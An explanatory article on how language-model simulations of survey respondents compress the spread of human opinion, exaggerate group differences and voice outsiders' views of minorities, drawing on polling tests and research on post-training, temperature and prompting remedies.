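# How language model simulations of people homogenise and misrepresent human views

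## How a language model is made to answer as a person

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow the words so far. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. A user can ask a chatbot to answer as a retired teacher in Ohio and get a plausible reply. Repeating the request with a thousand different descriptions of people produces a set of answers that looks like an opinion poll.

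Simulated populations often do not match real ones. Compared with real people, simulated people tend to differ too little from one another (homogenisation), their group membership determines their answers too much (stereotyping), and their opinions are too consistent with one another. Researchers have measured these distortions many times, but it is much less certain whether they change what users of the simulations believe about other people. Both the distortions and their possible effects are easier to understand after seeing how a model produces a single simulated answer.

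### One answer, step by step

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) includes the full instructions that the polling company Verasight gave a language model when it tested the method. Each request began with a persona prompt, a short description of the person to imitate. One example describes a 61-year-old white woman in Florida with a bachelor's degree and an income between $50,000 and $75,000, who is a moderate and votes as an independent. Verasight then asked whether she approves of the way Donald Trump is handling his job and gave five permitted answers, from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove" plus "don't know". Finally, it asked the model for the answer that was "most likely given the question and persona".

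The model treats all of this as one piece of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could follow. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is more likely than "bananas". Changing "come" to "eat" makes "bananas" the more likely word. A persona description likewise only changes the probabilities. Replacing "Republican" with "Democrat", for instance, lowers the probability of "approve".

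Next the software draws one answer at random, weighted by the probabilities. Suppose a question asks how worried a person is about crime, and the model assigns 50% to "very", 30% to "somewhat" and 20% to "not at all". Before the draw, the software adjusts these probabilities using a setting called temperature, *T*. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At 0.7 the split becomes roughly 57/28/15, and as *T* approaches zero the probability of the leading answer approaches 100%. A low temperature therefore reduces the variety of answers even when the model's original probabilities were right.

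The researcher then repeats the request with other personas, hundreds or thousands of times, and tallies and weights the answers as if people had given them. The set of answers is called a silicon sample. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research prefers "synthetic responses", because nobody has sampled anything. Its report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three uses, in order of rising risk: trying out a questionnaire before real people see it, filling gaps in human data, and replacing human respondents altogether.

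A base model has learned only to continue text, so a researcher who wants a vote from it must write the start of a sentence that a voter might have written. Developers turn a base model into an assistant that follows instructions through further training, called post-training, much of which uses human ratings. Verasight used post-trained models, so it could simply instruct them to play a respondent. Post-training also changes the probabilities a model assigns to different answers, and it is one likely cause of the lost variety among simulated people.

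Persona prompts vary widely in how much detail they contain. The shortest just ask a chatbot to make up a voter. Verasight supplied nine facts about each real respondent, but many people could share the same nine. A digital twin is a simulation of one real, identified person, built from that person's own interview or survey answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes the hope that rich data about a real individual will supply the idiosyncrasy that a short description lacks. To succeed, a twin has to match the person it simulates, whereas a silicon sample can get its totals right even when many of its individual answers are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Some products sold as "digital twins", however, correspond to no particular person.

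### What "the typical view" can mean

Suppose a model predicts that, of every 100 people who fit a certain persona, 50 are very worried about crime, 30 somewhat and 20 not at all, and that real people split exactly this way. Their typical view could be the average, which is 2.3 if the answers are scored 3, 2 and 1, a little above "somewhat". It could also be the most common answer (the mode), which is "very", or the whole 50/30/20 spread, which is what a poll reports.

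If the model is asked 100 times for the most likely answer, as in Verasight's prompt, it should return "very" every time. Each reply is the best available guess about the person concerned, and the mode is right, but the simulated poll reads 100/0/0 and leaves out the half of the population who would answer differently. The model's information is perfect in this example, so the disagreement is lost because the prompt asks for the most likely answer.

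A simulation can match the average and still get the distribution of answers wrong. One that splits 65/0/35 also averages 2.3 and also has "very" as its most common answer, but it contains nobody in the middle. A full silicon sample is less extreme than these toy cases because its personas differ from one another, so it can preserve differences between kinds of people. But it loses the disagreement among people who share a description, which is substantial when each persona has only nine facts.

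### From GPT-3 to OpinionQA

The term "silicon sample" comes from Argyle and colleagues, political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, who published their study in a journal in 2023. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. Their starting point was an obvious objection: the people who write the internet are not a cross-section of voters, so a model trained on the internet should not be either. Their answer was to split the problem in two. If *B* stands for a person's background and *V* for a vote, then

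P(*V*) = Σ P(*V* | *B*) × P(*B*),

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. The researchers took the mix of backgrounds, P(*B*), from a real national survey and asked the model only for P(*V* | *B*), the chance of a vote given a background. This repairs the make-up of the sample. It does nothing for the second factor, what people of a given background think, and there the method depends entirely on the model.

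For each participant in the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020, researchers wrote a first-person backstory from up to ten items, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party. They then recorded the probability that GPT-3 would complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name. The predicted vote shares were close to those in the survey. Mitt Romney's predicted share in 2012 was 39.1%, against 40.4% among participants. Trump's was 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020, an election later than anything in the model's training text.

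The simulated vote matched the person's real vote in 85% to 89% of cases. The figure was 97% for strong partisans in all three years, but for pure independents it was 59%, 62% and, in 2020, 53%, barely better than chance. Each backstory stated the person's party and ideology, so the prompt already contained much of the information needed to predict the vote. Argyle and colleagues wrote that they did not expect a silicon sample to match its human counterpart person by person. Their claim concerned patterns across groups in American politics, and they proposed using the method to pilot ideas before paying for human subjects.

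In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) examined the opinions that models give when they aren't assigned a persona. They assembled OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, and tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on it. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer option, rather than sampling answers. They then excluded refusals and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

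They scored the match with the human answers by how far responses would have to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other, so mistaking "very" for "somewhat" lowers the score less than mistaking it for "not at all". A perfect match scores 1, and the simulation above that made everyone very worried would score 0.65. Each of 60 demographic groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

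Post-training made OpenAI's models less representative. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderate and lower-income people, while the post-trained models' answers were closer to those of liberal, educated and well-off people. One post-trained model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and its approval of Joe Biden was 99%. Its most common answers matched those of Democrats well, but it showed almost none of the disagreement among them. When Santurkar and colleagues added a persona by asking models to answer as a member of one of 22 groups, most moved modestly towards that group's views, but the models still represented some groups better than others.

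These models are several generations old, and their particular leanings are little evidence of how current models lean. The distinction between the mode and the spread remains more useful.

### A test against 1,500 real people

For example, the survey company Verasight polled 1,500 American adults in June 2025. It then built a persona for each of them and had several OpenAI models answer the same questions as that persona. Because every simulated respondent had a real counterpart, both sets contained the same mix of ages, races and parties, and a difference in make-up could not explain a gap between their answers. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in simulated respondents failing, but it published the prompt, and anyone can repeat the experiment.

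The topline, meaning the result for the whole population, was off by an average of 4 percentage points per answer option with the best model and 23 with the worst. A client who buys a silicon sample without knowing which model produced it could therefore get anything from a rough estimate to a useless one. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, beat the newer o3 and GPT-5. GPT-4o-mini's results are shown below.

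| Answer | Real people | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump | 42% | 39% |
| Disapprove of Trump | 55% | 60% |
| Don't know (Trump) | 3% | 0% |
| Disapprove of Trump, Black adults | 70% | 85% |
| Disapprove of Trump, young adults | 68% | 76% |
| Limit local zoning rules to build more homes | 28% | 59% |
| Keep zoning rules unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know (zoning) | 29% | 0% |

Errors averaged 8 points for subgroups, the parts of the population that a poll reports separately, and were smaller for the population as a whole. The overall result makes the method look more accurate than it is, because overestimates in one group offset underestimates in another. Errors about individuals also offset each other. About a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump had simulated counterparts who approved, and the reverse error was about as common.

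The "don't know" rows are empty partly because the prompt asked for the most likely answer. However good the model is, such a prompt will almost never return an option that only 3% of people choose. The error on the zoning question is harder to attribute to the prompt. The simulation gave a clear majority to the position that fewer real people held, on a proposal that had barely featured in public debate when the model's training text ended.

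Verasight has since changed the request. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), its researchers had GPT-5.4 give a probability for every option, for instance 65% approve, 30% disapprove and 5% don't know, so that less common answers are still counted. They also gave the model much more detailed personas. The error on Trump approval fell to 2.1 points, about what a repeat of a real poll would show. But the error averaged 6.6 points across 16 questions, and ranged from 10 to 14 points when Democrats, Republicans and independents were considered separately. Morris and colleagues point out that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval, which makes it about the easiest question to simulate. In September 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reported that the Pew Research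 Center's own digital twins also gave poor estimates of public opinion overall, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

### Who uses simulated people

Pollsters have a motive to simulate respondents, since Morris and colleagues estimate that only 0.5% to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Gallup is evaluating simulated respondents built from in-depth interviews with members of its panel, Ipsos is developing panels of digital twins with a Stanford laboratory, and YouGov (2026) markets its own version. The Pew Research Center uses only real people for its opinion polls. Market research has moved faster. Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* that investors valued the year-old startup Simile at $2 billion in July 2026, and that the pharmacy chain CVS Health had already used 400,000 of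 Simile's twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Political campaigns can now test messages on simulated focus groups, though Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab warned in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) that models reproduce average behaviour well but outliers badly, and outliers are often the people who shift opinion. Teachers use models to play patients, pupils and historical figures, and writers use them to voice characters or stand in for an audience.

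## Why simulated people differ from each other too little

Novelli's point about missing outliers is easiest to check on questions with numerical answers. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York regularly asks American households how fast they expect prices to rise over the next year. In 2020 the median answer was about 3%, but individual answers ran from roughly −25% to +27%. Dalloul and Pfeifer asked language models playing households the same question, and *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (Towards Data Science, 2026) describes the result. Meta's Llama 3 also gave a median of about 3%, but 95% of its simulated households gave answers within a range two percentage points wide.

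Dalloul and Pfeifer repeated the exercise with five models and three surveys of inflation expectations. Between 44% and 70% of the human respondents gave an answer more than three points away from the most common one, but almost none of the simulated respondents did.

### How much spread goes missing

Variance compression measures homogenisation on a single question. It is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by the standard deviation of the human answers, where the standard deviation is roughly how far answers typically lie from their average. A ratio of 1 means that simulated people differ as much as real people do.

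In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) calculated this ratio for four public datasets. The median across questions was 0.63 and 0.58 in two collections of digital twins, 0.49 in a collection of social science experiments, and 0.99 in the American National Election Studies. Argyle and colleagues made the predictions for the election survey with GPT-3, a base model, from backstories that already stated each person's party and ideology. Later comparisons of ChatGPT with the same survey, which Li, Li and Qiu (2025) review in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, found that its averages looked about right but its answers varied too little.

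Pooling scores over time can also mask the lack of variation. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a simulated panel of finance chiefs gave optimism scores for 93 successive quarters. Within a single quarter, the standard deviation averaged 12.3, against 16.5 for real finance chiefs, a ratio of about 0.75. Over the whole period the gap was smaller, at 16.2 against 17.6, because the simulated panel's average moved more from quarter to quarter than the real panel's did.

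Simulated answers that vary too little are a problem even for researchers who only use them to plan a survey. The number of people needed to detect a given difference grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a researcher who relies on simulated answers with half the real standard deviation will recruit a quarter of the people the study needs.

### The best guess about each person

Some of the loss would occur even with a perfectly informed model. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and it splits exactly into two parts:

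total variance = variance between groups + average variance within groups.

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a question on a five-point scale, with averages of 3.4 and 2.6. Each average lies 0.4 from the overall average of 3, so the variance between groups is 0.4², or 0.16. If the standard deviation within each group is 1.2, the variance within groups is 1.44 and the total variance is 1.60. Group membership then explains 10% of the variation, and the other 90% is disagreement among people in the same group.

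A simulator given only each person's group minimises its squared error by answering 3.4 for everyone in the first group and 2.6 for everyone in the second. This removes all disagreement within groups, so the simulated population keeps only 32% of the human spread, and group membership explains all the spread that remains.

| | Real people | Simulator giving group averages | Simulator with some disagreement |
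|---|---|---|---|
| Group averages | 3.4 and 2.6 | 3.4 and 2.6 | 3.4 and 2.6 |
| Standard deviation within groups | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Spread compared with real people | 100% | 32% | 45% |
| Variation explained by group | 10% | 100% | 50% |

Both simulators would pass a check that looked only at group averages. The last row also shows why homogenisation and stereotyping tend to occur together. Removing disagreement within groups makes the differences between groups look more important, even if those differences are the right size.

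When the score counts exact matches instead of squared errors, the best guess is the most common answer. Li and colleagues give a short proof. If a share *p* of a group holds one of two views, and a model gives that view with probability *q*, the chance that the model matches a randomly chosen member is

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*).

Li and colleagues propose that models homogenise because their training rewards correct predictions, which they call the accuracy-optimization hypothesis. When a group is split between two views, a model matches more people the more often it gives the majority view, so it does best by always giving that view. In a group that splits 60/40, this matches 60% of people, while giving the two views in their true proportions would match only 52% on average.

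Developers train a base model by scoring the probability it assigned to the text that actually came next. For a group that splits 60/40, the model scores best by assigning 60% and 40%, so this training doesn't itself favour the majority view. That pressure can come from a prompt for the most likely answer, like Verasight's first one, from software that always picks the top option, or from post-training that rewards individual replies.

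In one dataset, Ahn and colleagues found that most of the variation the model missed came from lasting differences between people, rather than from carelessness in answering. Some people in the dataset had answered the same questions again about four weeks later, which showed how consistent their answers were. The researchers measured how far each person's answers departed from the average answer to each question. About 61% of the variance in these departures was stable and 39% was noise. The model's predictions accounted for only 5% of the variance.

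Most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions rather than a general tendency to give high or low answers. For example, someone may like jazz and dislike cilantro, and a description of them would not predict either taste. Ahn and colleagues also tested a predictor that gives everyone the average answer of the other participants. In all four datasets, it scored between 1.1 and 2.9 points higher than the language models on 100-point accuracy scales. A high accuracy score is therefore poor evidence that a simulation can tell people apart.

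### What post-training removes

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of the lost variety to the people who rate a model's replies. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters might favour a conventional reply over an unusual one that is just as good. Zhang and colleagues call this tendency typicality bias.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from a public set of human ratings. Both replies in a pair answered the same request, and raters had judged them equally correct. The researchers measured how typical each reply was by the probability that a base model assigned to its words. The more typical reply tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, and this held with two different base models. However, equally correct replies can differ in quality, and a clearly written reply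 may be both more predictable and more helpful, so some of the effect could be good judgement by the raters.

The mathematics shows how a mild preference can become a large loss of variety. Write *p* for the base model's probability of a reply. Zhang and colleagues model the rating as

rating = true quality + α log *p*,

where α is the strength of the typicality bias. Post-training raises the expected rating, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, and β sets the size of that penalty. If several replies are equally good, the best solution makes their new probabilities proportional to

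*p*^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare replies to common ones. In the earlier example of a 50/30/20 split on worry about crime, if α is twice β, γ is 3 and the split becomes 78/17/5. Lowering the temperature to one third would have the same effect. Opinion questions are especially susceptible to this because none of the permitted answers is better than the others, so typicality can determine which one the model gives.

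Ratings can't be the whole explanation, because much of the variety disappears before they are used. Zhang and colleagues measured this with Tulu 3, a family of models built from the base model Llama 3.1 70B, with a version from each stage of post-training. When they asked for poems, the base model scored 45.4% on a measure of diversity. The first stage, which trains the model to imitate example replies, reduced this to 20.8%. The second, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies, reduced it to 10.8%. Typicality bias in those comparisons could explain the second drop but not the first, which was more than twice as large.

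In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested the same family of models on opinions, using 10,000 answers that people in twelve countries gave to six World Values Survey questions. Each persona described, in about 60 words, the person's age, sex, religion, trust in others and general outlook, for example whether it was traditional or secular. In the table, a match means the model gave the person's exact answer.

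| Version of the model | Matches | Spread ratio | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After imitating example replies | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After comparisons between replies | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Comparison version, trained further on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

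The first stage, imitation of example replies, halved the spread and barely improved accuracy. Training on comparisons between replies restored a little of the spread, which is the opposite of what typicality bias predicts. So for opinions, at least in this family of models, the imitation stage caused most of the narrowing. Ziaei didn't isolate what in that stage was responsible, but a plausible cause is that the example replies usually pair each request with a single polished answer. The format may also matter. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the markers chatbots use to separate the user's words from the assistant's also narrow a model's output.

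The base model's answers varied more than real people's, and some of that variety was error. It matched people's answers less often than the 52.6% achieved by always giving each question's most common answer. Its overall distributions were still the closest to the human ones of any model Ziaei tested. The answers of every post-trained model in the study varied too little, including GPT-4o at 0.58, Claude Opus 4 at 0.60 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.87.

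Post-training can also push every persona towards the socially acceptable answer. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), GPT-4o and the version of Tulu trained on survey answers both showed no variation. Tulu answered 1 for all 1,544 people. The most common human answer was also 1, but the average was 3.4 in Kenya and 2.2 in Nigeria. Developers intend chatbots not to voice offensive opinions, but researchers studying attitudes to domestic violence need to know who holds them.

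### Why training on survey answers made it worse

The last row of the table seems surprising, because Ziaei trained that version on 100,000 real and varied answers to other questions in the same survey. The training method explains much of this result. Each example paired the answer of the person described, which the model should prefer, with a different answer from somebody else, which it should avoid. When people who fit the same description disagree, their examples train the model to prefer conflicting answers, and the majority's examples have more influence.

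This training can greatly exaggerate a majority. Suppose a question has two answers, and people of a given description split 60/40. Training to the theoretical optimum would multiply the model's odds of giving the majority answer by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), where β is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ziaei set β to 0.05, which makes the factor 1.5^20, or more than 3,000. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but it can still turn a modest majority into near-unanimity.

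Results from a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, support this account. Plain next-word training on the same survey data lowered its spread ratio only from 0.73 to 0.68, while training on pairs lowered it to 0.62. Ziaei then tried a reward meant to reflect the human distribution, which was higher for answers that were more common among people in the same country. The ratio fell to 0.21. By the same arithmetic as in Li and colleagues' proof, a model maximises this reward by giving the most common answer every time.

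The loss varied widely between countries. After survey training, the large model kept 11% of the human spread in Nigeria and 87% in Britain. To estimate how much of the loss the best-guess problem could explain, Ziaei grouped the survey's records by persona and calculated the spread that would remain if everyone gave the average answer for their persona. The ratio averaged 0.31, almost the same as in the invented example with two groups. In Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, the model's spread was below the level calculated this way for each country, so the model had lost even the differences that the descriptions predict.

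The figures for the five Western countries were around twice the floor or more, but this doesn't mean the model simulated people there well. The software always took the model's top answer, so all the variation came from differences between the descriptions. The descriptions must therefore have affected the model's answers more than the same traits affect real people's answers, which is stereotyping, although requiring whole-number answers can also inflate the figures. All the prompts were in English and there were only six questions, so the exact ratios may not apply to other surveys.

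### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, also called Verbalized Sampling, changes only the request. Instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user writes something like "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The software can then draw one of the five at random. In a stricter version, the user asks only for replies with a probability below 10%, which pushes the model towards less obvious ones.

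In theory, a post-trained model asked for a distribution still gives its most typical response, but that response is itself a varied set. To check this, Zhang and colleagues asked models to name US states. When asked for a distribution, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text. Direct requests mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas.

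In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests. On the poem test with Tulu, it kept about 67% of the base model's diversity after the comparison stage, while direct requests kept 24%. In simulated conversations where one person tried to persuade another to donate to a charity, the method brought donations closer to the real distribution, and some simulated people resisted or changed their minds. With GPT-4.1, it did about as well as a small model trained on the real conversations, though the simulated people still used more complex language than real ones.

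It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the probabilities and how much from requesting several replies at once. When human judges rated the variety of the jokes from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, a request for five jokes scored 2.93, and adding probabilities raised that only to 3.01. The probabilities made more difference for poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a simple request for all possible answers, or somewhat worse. In one comparison, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 87% of the possibilities with the method and 93% without it.

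For opinions, this remedy can make simulated people differ too much. Ziaei had GPT-4o write down a probability for each answer and then sampled answers from those probabilities, much as Verasight's later prompt did. The spread ratio rose from 0.61 to 1.34. On the question about wife-beating, it rose from 0 to 1.02, almost exactly matching the human spread. But on the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, simulated people now differed twice as much as real ones. Overall, the simulated distributions still moved somewhat closer to the human ones.

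Matches fell from 51% to 40%. Some of that drop would occur with any method that reproduced the real spread of answers, like the drop from 60% to 52% in the group that splits 60/40, so not all of it counts against this method. Simply telling GPT-4o to answer as a randomly chosen person who fits the profile, and not to give the most typical answer, raised the ratio only to 0.68.

### Answers the model has memorised

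A further problem with simulating inflation expectations is that official inflation figures, and news reports of what households expect, are widely available online. Dalloul and Pfeifer think the models probably recall a published number instead of simulating a household. They tried giving the models detailed personas matched to the census, telling them to answer as if they knew nothing after June 2018, and telling them not to look up statistics. None of these changes made the answers more varied.

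They then trained a small Llama 3 model to forget the official figures, while continuing to train it on other survey material to preserve its general abilities. Before this, 92% of its answers were identical to the most common one and none lay more than three points away. Afterwards, 24% were identical and 43% lay more than three points away, close to the 44% among real households. This is good evidence that memory of the official figures was part of the problem, though this kind of training can also disturb a model in other ways.

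Memorisation can't explain every distorted distribution. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against a 2010 experiment on instant noodle purchases in Korea, whose data had never been public. The models reproduced differences between the experimental conditions reasonably well, but none predicted the distribution of quantities bought better than a baseline that used the overall human distribution for every condition. Some models that matched the human averages well were further from the human distribution than the baseline was.

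### Why a higher temperature adds noise

Raising the temperature, the obvious way to get more varied answers, made little difference in Ziaei's tests of two models trained on survey answers. The tests raised it from 0 to 1, the setting that leaves a model's own probabilities unchanged. In the large model, this changed fewer than 4% of the answers and moved the spread ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. In the small model, the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65, but the distributions came no closer to the human ones.

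The model's probabilities were therefore too concentrated, and sampling from them faithfully couldn't help. Temperatures above 1 would flatten them. If typicality bias were the only cause, a temperature equal to γ would restore the base model's probabilities exactly. Ziaei didn't go that high, but Yun and colleagues found that models still wrote similar stories at high temperatures. Zhang and colleagues tested temperatures up to 1.4 on poems and still got a better balance of variety and quality from Verbalized Sampling than from direct requests.

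Raising the temperature can't always recover the real spread of answers. Suppose real people who fit a persona split 50/30/20, but a post-trained model gives 98/1/1. Because the model gives the two rare answers the same probability, they stay equal at every temperature. A temperature of about 6.6 gives 50/25/25, but no temperature gives 50/30/20. Temperature also can't change the order of the answers, so if the model ranks the wrong answer first, it stays first until all the answers are equally likely. When a model writes sentences instead of picking an option, such high temperatures also introduce words that make no sense.

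Simulated answers can have the correct spread on every question and still lose the connections between a person's opinions. For example, someone who is unusually worried about crime may also be unusually keen on hiring more police. If the software randomly draws each answer separately, only the persona connects the simulated person's two opinions. That may not matter for a poll that reports one question at a time, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know which people hold an opinion or which opinions go together.

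The same problem appears when further training adds the extra variety. Dalloul and Pfeifer's retrained model came close to the human spread, but it gave the most educated people the highest inflation expectations, contrary to the pattern among real households. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained on people's earlier survey answers. The training raised the spread from 63% to 93% of the human level, but the share of the variation in people's answers that the model captured through their views on particular questions fell from 4.3% to 1.7%.

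## How simulated groups become stereotypes with tidy opinions

A simulated population can have varied opinions and still attach them to the wrong people, as Dalloul and Pfeifer's retrained model did with education and inflation. The problem is easiest to see when a persona prompt names a social group. In the summer of 2023, researchers asked GPT-4 for an opinion on immigration from the perspective of an American with impaired vision. The reply included the phrase "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which seems an unlikely starting point for someone with impaired vision.

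### Members and outsiders

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested whether such replies resemble what members of a group write about themselves or what outsiders imagine them writing. They chose 16 identities based on race, gender, age, disability and combinations of race and gender, and recruited 3,200 people in the United States. Members of each group answered as themselves, and outsiders answered as they thought a member would, so a White participant might write as a Black person. Four language models then answered the same questions 100 times for each identity.

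Participants and models answered in their own words. One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Others covered political topics on which the groups differ most, or asked whether a message was offensive. The researchers used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. After deleting words that named the identity, they checked whether each model reply was closer to the most similar answer from a group member or to the most similar imitation by an outsider. They also used five other measures of similarity.

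On the question about life in America, four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, outsiders were closer in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and in just over half for people with impaired vision, Generation Z and women, but in only 15 for White people. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive. The comparisons are not independent, because all six measures were applied to the same replies, but the result for people with impaired vision and non-binary people held on both the life in America question and the political questions.

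Wang and colleagues trace the effect to how people write. People seldom mention their own race or disability, so a phrase like "a blind person" in a model's training text may well have been written by somebody else. White people, for example, rarely describe themselves as White, but other people do describe them that way. If this explanation is right, a name in the prompt should work better than a label, because names often appear next to text that the named person wrote. When the researchers replaced "a Black man" with names such as "Darnell Pierre", most models gave replies closer to those of Black participants. Names made less difference for White men and women.

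The replies were also too alike. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 replies from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Replies written as a non-binary person kept mentioning how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored, while one real participant described using both "he" and "they". Wang and colleagues attribute this sameness to next-word training, which they think rewards a model for producing the most likely text. But next-word training doesn't by itself favour the majority view, and their results fit Ziaei's finding about example replies at least as well as they fit this explanation. One of their models was trained on example replies with the moralising ones removed, and its answers were still too uniform.

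### The argument about harm

Wang and colleagues argue that these errors matter more than their size suggests for groups that outsiders have often spoken for. Autistic people have tended to want accommodations and less stigma, but policy has followed caretakers and relatives who asked for medical treatment. Designers have blindfolded sighted people instead of asking blind people. A simulation that sounds like an outsider repeats this practice, and its user may believe that the group has been heard. Uniform answers also do harm by hiding differences within a group, such as those between Black and White women.

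Another objection is that asking a model to answer "as a Black woman" treats race and gender as the reason people differ. GPT-4 began responses with phrases such as "Hey girl!" when given that persona and "Hey, friend!" when given that of a White man. Researchers who use demographic personas only to collect a wider range of ideas could instead use everyday details, such as a pet's name and a favourite meal. Wang and colleagues found that personas built from such details produced at least as much variety with most models.

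The case against simulating people is strongest when the simulation replaces them on a question about their own experience. It is much weaker for a pilot study that precedes one with real participants, or for labelling messages, where the models showed little of the problem. Wang and colleagues accept both uses in some circumstances. They studied the models' replies and inferred the harm from history, but did not measure how the replies affected anyone who read them. Part of the objection would still apply to a perfectly accurate simulation, because the people concerned would still have had no say.

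### Do simulated groups differ too little or too much?

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) report in *When Synthetic Users Fail* that language models exaggerate the differences between groups, although the common criticism that models "flatten" groups suggests those differences disappear. They gave four models the demographic profiles of real participants in two surveys: the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972, and the World Values Survey, from which they used 63 countries. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama 3. For each question, they calculated how much of the variation in answers was explained by group membership, both among the real participants and in the simulation.

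One question was whether it is better for everyone if the man achieves outside the home and the woman takes care of the family. Political views, from liberal to conservative, explained about 10% of the variation in real people's answers and 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. On confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the real variation and up to 67% of the simulated variation. Between 13% and 24% of real people in every political category had a great deal of confidence in banks. Anyone relying on the simulation would have concluded that trust in banks splits Americans along political lines.

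These are extreme cases. Across all combinations of questions and traits, the median excess for Sonnet 4.6, the stronger Claude model, was 8 percentage points in the American survey and 11 in the international one. Nearly all the excesses in the international survey were too large to be due to chance. Sonnet 4.6 stereotyped more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on most comparisons, so greater capability did not help. Asking for a probability for every option instead of a single answer didn't consistently help either.

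A simulation can make the people within each group too alike and also exaggerate the differences between groups. Group membership explains more of the variation if the group averages move apart, if people within each group become more alike, or if both happen. Wang and colleagues measured variety within groups and found too little of it. Chen and colleagues also measured the distance between groups. They calculated the share of each group that chose answers at the top of the scale, then took the difference between the highest and lowest shares. With Sonnet 4.6, the group averages did move apart, as the median gap was 2.3 times the real one in the American survey and 2.5 times in the international one.

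The wider gaps between groups probably don't account for the whole effect. When the share of variation explained by politics rises from 10% to 65%, the ratio of variance between groups to variance within them becomes about 17 times as large. Variance between groups grows with the square of the gap, so the typical gap, which is 2.3 times as wide in the simulations, multiplies that variance by a little over 5. If the gap on gender roles widened by that much, the variance within groups must also have fallen to about a third of its real level.

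Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, report figures that separate the two changes. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and asked them 15 attitude questions. The personas included country and personal values as well as demographics. The table sets the total variance of the real answers to 1, and its last two rows are approximations derived from the shares that Suchecki and Florès report.

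| Variance | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Not explained by the persona | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The simulations inflated differences between personas to two or three times their real size and shrank differences among people with the same persona to between a fifth and a third of their real size. These errors nearly cancelled in Gemini's answers, which had about 94% of the real standard deviation, so Gemini would almost have passed a test that checked only for variance compression.

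A model can exaggerate or erase differences between groups simply by giving each person their group's most common answer. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. Simulated support becomes 100% and 0%, so a 20-point gap grows to 100 points. If the real figures are 80% and 60%, both groups come out at 100% and the gap disappears. Simulated gaps also do not always widen, since Morris and colleagues report that Verasight's later digital twins pulled every party group toward an even split.

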